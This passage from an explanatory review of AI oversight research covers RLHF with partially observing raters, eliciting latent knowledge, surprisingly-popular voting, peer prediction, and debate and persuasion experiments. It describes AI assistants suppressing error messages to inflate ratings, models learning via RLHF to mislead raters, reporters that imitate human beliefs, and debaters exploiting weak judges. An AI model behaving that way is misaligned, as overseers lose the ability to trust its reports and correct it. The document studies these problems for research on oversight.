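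Approval can still change when the facts about traffic do not. If the chatbot learns to word the claim more convincingly and belief rises to 0.8, approval rises by 21 points to 76%, and training on informed votes would reward this as an improvement.

Now suppose that a fifth of the raters work for the council and have seen the data. They approve of the answer 90% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, while everyone else votes as before:

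| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check, plain wording | 55% | 55% |
| Nobody can check, persuasive wording | 76% | 76% |
| A fifth can check, plain wording | 62% | 48% |
| A fifth can check, persuasive wording | 79% | 65% |

The informed share now depends partly on the truth. A persuasive false answer gets 65%, more than the 62% for a plainly worded true answer. With these numbers, the true answer gets the larger share only if more than about 23% of raters can check.

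The council employees could tell the other raters what they saw. But those raters can't distinguish an employee who has seen the data from someone who pretends to have seen it, so they can't check the employee's report either.

### Rating what one can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied RLHF with raters who see only part of what an AI system did. The rater sees some observation $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The formula for the rater's choice is the usual one, except that it contains the value the rater expects instead of the real value $G$:

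$$P(o \text{ beats } o')=\sigma\big(\beta\,(E[G\mid o]-E[G\mid o'])\big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets how reliably the rater picks the option that seems better. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns how good each course of action looks and trains the AI to look good.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant has to install software for a graphics card, and the rater reads only the log. If the installation fails, the log shows an error unless the assistant suppresses error messages. A rater who finds no message about the software can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, an assistant that hides its errors gets better ratings than one that shows them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the assistant's behaviour looks better to the rater than the best possible behaviour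 would, and leads the rater to overestimate the result by more on average.

Raters can also be too suspicious. In a second example, the assistant installs a Python package, and a successful installation normally leaves the log empty. The assistant can turn on detailed logging to prove that it succeeded, but the rater would rather not read pages of output. If the rater doubts that an empty log means success, training still favours the detailed log. This is overjustification, in which the AI does worse by the rater's own standards to stop the rater underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

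In simulations of the second example, a rater who thought an empty log had a 90% chance of meaning success ended up with an assistant that skipped the installation. A rater who put the chance at 10% got the detailed log. The best choice in both cases was to install the package with normal logging.

Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always produce the same observation. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best is not the best, and the best behaviour does not look best, then the behaviour that looks best must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also covers DPO.

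A chatbot's answer about the congestion charge could fail in similar ways. It could leave out that the sensors were broken for a month, or include six tables the user didn't want, because raters trust answers with tables. Arguments help by giving raters more to observe. Once a critic reports that the sensors were broken, omitting that fact no longer improves the answer's rating. But an informed vote is still based on observations, so if the arguments leave two possibilities open, the theorem applies to informed votes too.

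Lang and colleagues assume, favourably to the AI, that the observations depend only on what happened. Their analysis therefore leaves out systems that describe their own results, such as one that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. A chatbot writes the text that its raters read, which gives it more ways to mislead them.

This also assumes that raters don't know how the AI chooses what to do. If they knew exactly, and reasoned perfectly, they would judge its behaviour correctly on average even without seeing the results. Raters who had learned that the chatbot words false claims as persuasively as true ones would ignore the wording, and their belief would fall from 0.8 back to 0.5. They would have to learn this again for each new version of the chatbot.

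### Allowing for what raters believed

A developer who knows what raters could see might try to correct for their limited view. Lang and colleagues examined the most favourable case, in which the developer knows exactly what raters believe after each observation and has unlimited votes. Even then, the developer may be unable to work out from the votes what the raters want.

In the graphics software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. We can therefore infer from the votes only the average value of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If the rater thinks they are equally likely, the average is 5 when each is worth 5, but also when success with suppressed errors is worth 100 and success without suppression is worth −90. The second pair of values fits every vote perfectly, but a developer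 who settled on it would train an assistant to hide its errors.

To state this generally, let $\mathbf{B}$ be the matrix that converts the real value of each sequence of events into the value a rater expects after each observation. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that adds up the rewards in each sequence. The votes determine the real values, apart from an additive constant, only if

$$\ker \mathbf{B}\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma=\{0\}$$

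The left side contains every change to the values that some reward function could produce and that would leave every vote unchanged. Lang and colleagues call this set the ambiguity. In the Python package example, it contains only zero, so a developer who knew the rater's beliefs could work out what the rater wanted. Small errors in the developer's account of those beliefs would then cause only small errors in the values.

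Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases, two for each example. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. The corrected version found it in three cases, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because the votes had left the values ambiguous. In the remaining case the assistant still hid its errors. They also construct an example in which some of the values that fit the votes lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF produces.

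*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes raters' beliefs in terms of features that people care about, because it is unrealistic to expect a rater to assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer had known that these people believed the hand was holding the ball, the developer could have counted their approval in favour of grasping rather than what the hand had done.

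In their model, $R_\omega$ is how much the rater values feature $\omega$, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how far the rater believes the feature is present after observation $o$, and $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how far it is present in the actual behaviour $\xi$:

$$\text{rating}(o)=\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)R_\omega,\qquad \text{real value}(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)R_\omega$$

The ratings determine the real values if we can build the actual combinations of features by adding and subtracting multiples of the believed combinations.

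The unpublished traffic data can illustrate this if we treat approval rates as ratings. Let the two features be that the claim is true and that it is false. An undecided rater then has beliefs of (0.5, 0.5). If every answer leaves raters undecided, the developer always sees 55% approval, which is consistent with raters who value truth, raters who don't care whether a claim is true, and raters who prefer falsehoods.

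Now suppose the persuasive wording moves beliefs to (0.8, 0.2) and approval to 76%. A claim that is certainly true has features (1, 0), which equals five-thirds of (0.8, 0.2) minus two-thirds of (0.5, 0.5). The same combination of approval rates gives

$$\tfrac{5}{3}\times 0.76-\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.55=0.90$$

A similar calculation gives 0.20 for a false claim. The developer has learned how much raters value the truth without showing them any claims they could check, but the calculation requires knowing how strongly the raters believed each claim. If the developer thought the persuasive wording had raised belief to 0.9 instead of 0.8, the estimates would be 0.81 and 0.29.

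The developer still doesn't know whether the claim is true. To score an answer, the developer needs $\lambda$, the features the answer really has, and Lang and Forré assume it knows how to calculate them. It can look up the positions of the hand and the ball in a robot simulation, but it can't look up whether traffic fell. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of a large AI model might supply suitable features, but their paper is theoretical and they have not tried this.

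### Reporting and predicting

An AI model might know things that raters can't check. For example, it may have read the council's internal reports in training, or noticed a pattern in other data that people have missed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to get a model to report such knowledge. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model has to account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly, but nobody watching the footage would notice it.

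One could train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions about what the model knows. The usual example is a diamond in a guarded room. People judge whether the diamond is still there in simple situations where they can tell, and the reporter learns to match their answers. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two very different reporters that would pass this training, called direct translation and the human simulator. Direct translation converts the model's own picture of the room into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that conclusion.

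A model that reports the truth and one that reports what people believe give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. Their answers differ if a thief takes a diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera watching it, but people can't label that case correctly, so the training data can't include the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about a chatbot. If the questioner makes no mistakes in the training examples, training doesn't favour telling the truth over telling the questioner what they already believe.

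An estimator of informed votes is a human simulator by design. If the underlying model has good evidence that traffic did not fall, but nobody has offered that evidence as an argument, the correct estimate is still 55%.

Random full review would not turn the estimator into a reporter, and could push it towards being a human simulator. Suppose that reviewers spend an afternoon on the question, find only the council's press release, and believe it. A reporter that predicts disapproval because the claim is false will look inaccurate, while a human simulator that predicts approval will look accurate. The more of these reviews the developer trains on, the more strongly training favours the human simulator in the cases where a reporter would be more useful.

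Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to one obvious fix, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more or depend more on the model's internal state. The reason for the fix was that a human simulator ignores everything in that state that a person couldn't see. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities a person would consider. When raters are undecided about traffic, it would answer "true" half the time and "false" half the time. Its answers would vary and depend on the internal state, but they would contain no information about traffic.

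Other researchers look for the knowledge inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) extends this approach with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to find patterns that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false. If people can train a probe only on questions they can answer, its usefulness for claims they can't verify depends on whether the same patterns hold for those claims.

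A working reporter could contribute to the informed vote, because its answer would be another argument for raters to consider. Suppose raters know it is right 90% of the time. An answer of "true" would raise their belief from 0.5 to 0.9 and approval to 83%, while "false" would lower approval to 27%. But raters would need a reason to trust the reporter, and a good record on questions that people can check isn't enough, because a human simulator would have the same record.

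### The surprisingly popular answer

Another approach uses the knowledge of the few raters who can check a claim, without having to identify them or persuade others to believe them. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people what they think the answer is and what percentage of others will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

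The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people say yes, but 90% would if Philadelphia were the capital. People know both percentages, but they don't know which situation they are in.

Let us add the assumption that everyone starts out thinking the two situations are equally likely. Someone whose own information suggests yes should then put a 60% chance on Philadelphia being the capital, because 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) is 0.6. They expect the share of yes votes to be

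$$0.6\times 90\%+0.4\times 60\%=78\%$$

Someone whose information suggests no puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 20%, since 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) is 0.2, and expects 66% of people to say yes. If 60% of people have information suggesting yes and 40% have information suggesting no, the average prediction is that about 73% will say yes. Only 60% do, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule picks it. If Philadelphia were the capital, the average prediction would be about 77% and the actual share 90%, so the rule would pick "yes".

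The rule works because every prediction of an answer's vote share lies between the share it would get if it were right and the share it would get if it were wrong. The first share is always higher, so unless everybody is certain, the average prediction for the right answer is too low.

Prelec and colleagues prove that asking people how confident they are can't, in general, replace asking them to predict others' answers, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They construct two questions for which two-thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and the rest say no with 83% confidence. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, but no method that uses only votes and confidence can distinguish them. People's predictions distinguish the two questions, because on average people expect about 81% to say yes to the first and 42% to the second.

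The surprisingly popular rule also did well with real people, making 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. For art, participants judged whether a work cost more than $30,000. Professionals know that most works don't, and each relied on this same fact when voting, so for a work priced at $100,000 the majority was right only about 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. This corrects the overcounting of widespread evidence that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe.

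### When the rule fails

We can apply the same reasoning to the unpublished traffic data. A fifth of raters can check the claim, and approval is 48% if it is false and 62% if it is true. Suppose everyone knows these percentages. Those who can't check predict 55%, halfway between the two, and those who can check predict the right figure. If the claim is false, the average prediction is about 54% and actual approval is 48%. If it is true, the average prediction is about 56% and actual approval is 62%. Approval is therefore below the average prediction if the claim is false and above it if the claim is true, even though four-fifths of the raters don't know whether traffic fell.

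If nobody can check, everyone predicts 55% approval and 55% approve, so there is no difference between prediction and result to learn from. The rule can only use evidence that somebody has. Prelec and colleagues accept that it may select the wrong answer if that evidence is incomplete or misleading. For example, if the council employees had all seen the same faulty spreadsheet, the rule would select the answer the spreadsheet supported.

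The rule can still work when the wording is persuasive, but only if raters know how persuasive it is. With that wording, a false claim gets 65% approval. Raters who can't check the claim believe it with probability 0.8. If they realise that the wording has also persuaded others, they predict 76% approval. The average prediction across all raters is then about 74%, so the false claim is still less popular than predicted. If they don't realise this, and make the same predictions as they did for the plain wording, the average is about 54%, and the false claim becomes surprisingly popular. The rule would therefore fail if a chatbot learned to persuade people in ways they didn't notice.

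People seem to make roughly the kind of prediction the rule needs. They tend to think that others agree with them, which *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) interprets as treating one's own answer as a sample of one. That fits the Philadelphia example, where people who say yes expect more yes votes than people who say no do. If people have no idea what others think, they may predict an even split. The economist Aurélien Baillon points out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* that the surprisingly popular answer is then the majority's.

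With more than two answers, several can be more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues have a version of the method for this case, but it assumes that the people who vote for an answer think that answer more likely than other voters do. Suppose A is correct, and those who vote for A give it a 40% chance, while those who vote for B give A 45% and B 55%. The B voters are then more confident in A than the A voters are, and the method would wrongly select B. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives another example, with three possible answers, in which the most surprisingly popular one is wrong.

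Comparing answers two at a time avoids some of these difficulties. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons to rank four items, with questions about geography, films and art. They asked 720 online workers for their own answers and for a simple prediction of other people's, such as which item most would put first. Combining the two recovered the true order better than the standard voting rules they tried, which use only the votes. The combination helped even where the votes and the predictions were each no better than guessing. Raters of AI outputs already compare two answers at a time, so also asking them for a prediction would not change the task much.

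The second question would have to be about the claim, though, not the whole answer. An answer may be surprisingly popular because people liked its tone more than expected, which is unrelated to the claim about traffic. Prelec and colleagues also asked participants whether they liked each artwork and how many others would, but their paper used only the price judgements.

Raters who favour a particular answer could cheat by predicting that few people will choose it, which makes its actual share of the votes look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying raters using the Bayesian truth serum, an earlier method of Prelec's that rewards both accurate predictions and votes for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. In theory, raters then do best by being honest.

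### Peer prediction between language models

The truth serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which reward people for honest answers when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer $A_t$ is, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer $A_s$. The second model's score is the improvement:

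$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

If the expert gives $A_t$ a 30% chance at first and 60% after reading $A_s$, the score is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A fluent but uninformative answer leaves the chance at 30% and scores zero. Each model's total comes from repeating this for every pair of models and every expert. The idea is that someone who knows the solution to a tricky problem can often guess the mistakes others will make, while someone who has made a mistake can't guess the solution.

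The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive, and trained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In tests of detecting deceptive models, direct judges did worse than guessing against models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, including at gaps of more than a hundredfold.

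These are striking results for supervising a model that knows more than its raters, but the theory behind them has demanding conditions. If all the models and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, which needs many participants and many experts. Their formula requires about 1,470 of each when there are four possible answers, disagreement is fairly moderate (their two measures of variation add up to 2), a model can gain at most 0.1 by lying, and the guarantee has a 5% chance of failing. The training experiment had four participants, all copies of the same model, so the experimental results, not the theorem, support using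 the method at that scale.

Honest answers can also be false. If every model has read the council's press release and none has seen the sensor data, they will all honestly repeat the release's figure, even if it is wrong. If one model has seen the data and knows that the others haven't, it should still score best by reporting what it saw, provided the expert understands that models without the data will answer differently. If the expert expects all the models to agree, the informed model can score higher by repeating the press release. The surprisingly popular rule has a similar weakness, because it depends on raters knowing how others would vote.

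Qiu and colleagues measured the gain in truthfulness on questions with known answers, because that was the only way to find out whether the method worked. Their results don't show how well it would work on claims that neither the raters nor the developer can check.

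## Experiments with judges who cannot check the answer

Researchers can simulate an uncheckable claim by asking judges a question whose answer the researchers know but the judges cannot check. The judges may lack the source text, the time to read it or the expertise to understand it. They hear arguments and choose an answer, which the researchers compare with the correct one. If the judges also answer before hearing the arguments, the researchers observe both $V_i(\varnothing)$ and $V_i(S)$ and know whether each vote was right.

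Most of these experiments use debate or consultancy. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and can rebut each other. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign, and the judge can ask questions. The researchers usually assign the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, where a rater reads a chatbot's case for its own answer and nobody argues against it. Debate comes closer to producing an informed vote, although a few hundred words from each side may cover only a small part of $A$.

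### Stories the judge has not read

The early experiments used hard comprehension questions about long texts, and the first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a text write one convincing case for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Judges who hadn't read the whole text were no more accurate with these arguments than without them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counterarguments, but judges were still about equally accurate with and without the arguments.

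Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges never saw the passage, but the debaters, who were also people, could reveal short quotations from it. Judges found the right answer more reliably after a debate than after a consultancy. Mistakes by the honest debater caused 46% of the errors in debates, and a more skilled debater would avoid them. In consultancies, 52% of errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser would do better.

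Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. The models had read a science-fiction story that the judges had not. Software checked each quotation the models gave against the text and marked it as verified if it matched exactly, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Human judges chose correctly 60% of the time when they had just the question and two possible answers, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. The debate figure is close to the 89% that earlier researchers had measured among people who could read the text. However, Khan and colleagues expected such readers to do better on the questions in this study, because they had kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.

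When Khan and colleagues made the advisers more skilled by generating several arguments and using the most persuasive one, a language-model judge became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies.

Kenton and others (2024) then compared debate and consultancy across many tasks, with weaker language models as judges. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), these judges too were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the adviser was wrong half the time. But when the judge could see all the text the debaters had, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Later researchers have therefore studied whether debate still helps human judges when the debaters have no hidden text to quote.

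### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half who were sceptical. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked each claim against scientific papers. The participants' advisers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received relevant sources and cited them. Each session lasted three rounds and about 11 minutes, and participants could ask questions throughout.

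Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Judges with mainstream views gained about seven points from debate and lost about seven from consultancy. Sceptics gained seven points from debate and five from consultancy, so the format made little difference to them. Rahman and colleagues put debate's advantage among sceptics at 4.7 points because they compared final accuracy, but the sceptics who watched debates had started almost three points ahead. Even the 4.7-point gap was not statistically significant.

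The overall result for consultancy combines two large, opposite changes. The figures Rahman and colleagues report for each type of session imply that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one.

How well consultancy compares with debate therefore depends on how often the adviser is right. If $q$ is the probability that it argues for the right answer, and judges respond as they did in this experiment, then

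$$\text{accuracy after consultancy}=0.84q+0.37(1-q)$$

The judges' accuracy would be about 60% with $q$ at 0.5, and would reach the 70% they achieved with debate when $q$ is about 0.7. A chatbot that is right nine times out of ten would bring judges to about 79%, which is better than debate did here but below the 90% they would get by accepting everything the chatbot said.

This matters because a real chatbot usually argues for the answer it considers most likely, a setup researchers call open consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with human judges in which opposing arguments or guidance on research gave no overall advantage over open consultancy. So the experiments show that debate protects judges from an adviser who is often wrong, but they provide less evidence that it improves on an adviser who is usually right. A developer who cannot measure $q$, for example because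 nobody can check the claims, may still want that protection.

### Technical claims without a source text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments with human judges. It used 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror life and supersonic aircraft. For each question, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The debaters had no source text to quote, so their only advantage over the judges was that they knew more. The judges were 507 people without relevant expertise, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic. Each person judged only one question.

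Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant.

The gain from debate may be less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below chance. If they had ignored the debate and guessed again at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that rise alone is a little over half the observed gain. Accuracy after the debate was also low, so a developer who perfectly predicted these judges' final votes would still have the wrong answer 42% of the time.

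Combining votes helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues put the judges into small groups and took a majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by the judges' stated confidence gave 65.3%. Discussing the question in groups for three to ten minutes after reading the debate did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

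Confidence also helped identify which judgements were more likely to be right. Judges who had read a debate, including those who later joined a discussion, were right 61.3% of the time. When they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75.0% of the time, but they were this confident in only about a quarter of their judgements. A developer could therefore ask raters how confident they are in each vote, and give less weight to informed votes that raters doubt.

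Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one claim helps people judge a related claim. After reading the debate, 58.4% of judges answered the related question correctly, which was not significantly above chance. Accuracy was almost the same for the original claim. The researchers take this similarity as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better.

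### Language models as judges

Language models did not respond to the debates as people did. Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic, much as a developer might when simulating raters. Its accuracy fell from 52.3% to 50.8% after debate. The versions given true beliefs became slightly more accurate and those given false beliefs slightly less, so both moved towards the belief in their instructions. Someone using this model to predict the human judges' votes would have expected a small decline, but the humans' accuracy rose by 16 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same kind of instructions, gained about ten points.

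The effect of debate also varied among models without assigned beliefs. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

A model can also be a poor substitute for raters because it judges more accurately than they do. Rahman and colleagues gave language models the demographic details and beliefs of their human participants. After debates, these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. The extra accuracy is useful for finding the truth, but a developer who used these models to estimate how often people would be right would overestimate by about eight points.

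Some researchers use model judges to train other models, regardless of how people would vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate can help a weaker model assign rewards to a stronger one's answers. Carro and colleagues cite another experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

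### Raters after RLHF

The researchers in the debate experiments told the advisers which answer to defend. A model trained with RLHF learns from approval alone, and may become more convincing without anyone asking it to. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the study in which approval rose after training but correctness barely improved.

Their raters had access to the evidence but not enough time to use it. For question answering, 35 people had three minutes per question to decide whether a model had chosen the right one of two answers, with access to a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words). For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

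The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a different reward model each time. One reward model had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena, and the other from earlier judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which stood in for the checks people usually make.

| | Raters' error rate, before to after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before to after RLHF |
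|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column compares the two versions of the model only on questions that both got wrong. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance on these questions. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after the model was trained. Reduced effort does not explain the increase, since raters used the full three minutes per question in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

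These figures describe what happened to the raters, but there is a serious dispute about why the model changed. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-ran part of the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that the original code had cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the passage at all. In these conditions, the model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have rewarded it for doing so.

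Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then used a newer model that could read longer texts, gave the full passage to both models, and let the trained model reason before answering. RLHF with the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed close to 50% in the original experiment. In their replication of the original setup, accuracy had fallen as reward rose. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, this no longer happened, but the model learned little.

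The re-run covered one of the three settings and did not include human raters. It therefore does not challenge the measured error rates, but it undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF causes them. The programming results are also in some doubt because the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues answered that the limited information was deliberate. The first author pointed out that the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment had not read the story either. But those judges saw verified quotations and heard an opponent, and the reward model had neither. On this reading, the original experiment tests what happens when a developer trains on approval from someone who can't check anything, and the result is what the theory of partial observation would predict. The re-run suggests that access to the text makes a large difference, but it restored the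 text to both the chatbot and the reward model, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from a better-informed judge.

### When models supply the arguments

Language models would probably write many of the arguments in $A$, because they are cheaper than people. Two recent experiments compared how persuasive models and people are.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) asked people ten quiz questions, each with two options, and paid them for correct answers. Each quiz taker chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for persuading them. For each question, the software randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew the advice might be unhelpful and were not allowed to search the web.

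When the partner argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time with Claude and 85.1% with a human. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, they chose that wrong answer 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. There were only two options, so quiz takers with a deceptive partner were right about 54% of the time with Claude and 65% with a human. If both kinds of question are equally common, average accuracy is about 71% with Claude and 75% with a human. People were less accurate overall with Claude, the more persuasive partner, because its advantage was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern for persuasive consultants.

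Claude's influence declined during the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. People may therefore learn to discount an unreliable adviser if they deal with it repeatedly. But these quiz takers had an adviser that was wrong half the time, and one that was wrong less often would give them fewer chances to learn.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared current models with much stronger human persuaders. In their main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The whole project covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

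| Persuader | Shift in agreement relative to the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over a control conversation, while canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

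These experiments did not measure whether persuasion made people more accurate, because a policy proposal or a donation has no correct answer. But Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' factual claims, using an automated system that searched the web. The results give little reason to expect raters to sort good arguments from bad ones. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

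The number of claims the AI made seems to explain much of its advantage. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. This restriction changed speed and length together, so it does not isolate the effect of the number of claims.

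This means that the informed votes a developer collects will depend partly on the arguments supplied. Suppose a model writes thirty claims in defence of the answer about the congestion charge, and a human critic writes five against it. Raters who read everything may move towards the answer just because its defence is longer. The definition of $A$ allows this because it includes every argument that anyone offers, with no limit on how many come from one side. Khan and colleagues capped each transcript at 900 words, and a similar cap for each side would remove the advantage of volume, but a model could still choose which true facts to leave out.

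Neither persuasion experiment included an opponent. The debate experiments suggest that an opposing AI might cancel much of the effect, but it would have to be about as capable as the persuading AI.

The result also depends on when raters vote. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. An informed vote collected straight after the arguments may therefore differ from the view the same rater holds months later. $V_i(S)$ does not specify a time, so the developer has to choose one.

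### Conditions that helped

The table compares the experiments that reported human judges' accuracy. For Wen and colleagues, it gives accuracy before and after the model's training, because their raters judged each output only once.

| Study | What judges lacked | Check on quotations | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The story | Software verified exact matches | 60% without help, 78% with consultancy, 88% with debate |
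| Rahman and colleagues | Expertise | Advisers cited sources they had received | Consultancy: 61% to 60%. Debate: 63% to 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Expertise | No source text to quote | Consultancy: 51% to 49%. Debate: 41% to 58% |
| Liu, Salvi and colleagues | Permission to look anything up | None | 89% when Claude argued for the right answer, 54% when it argued for the wrong one |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | Time (3 minutes) | Raters could search the passage | 57–59% before RLHF, 42–52% after |
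| Wen and colleagues, programs | Time (10 minutes) | Raters could run the program | 69% before RLHF, 54% after |

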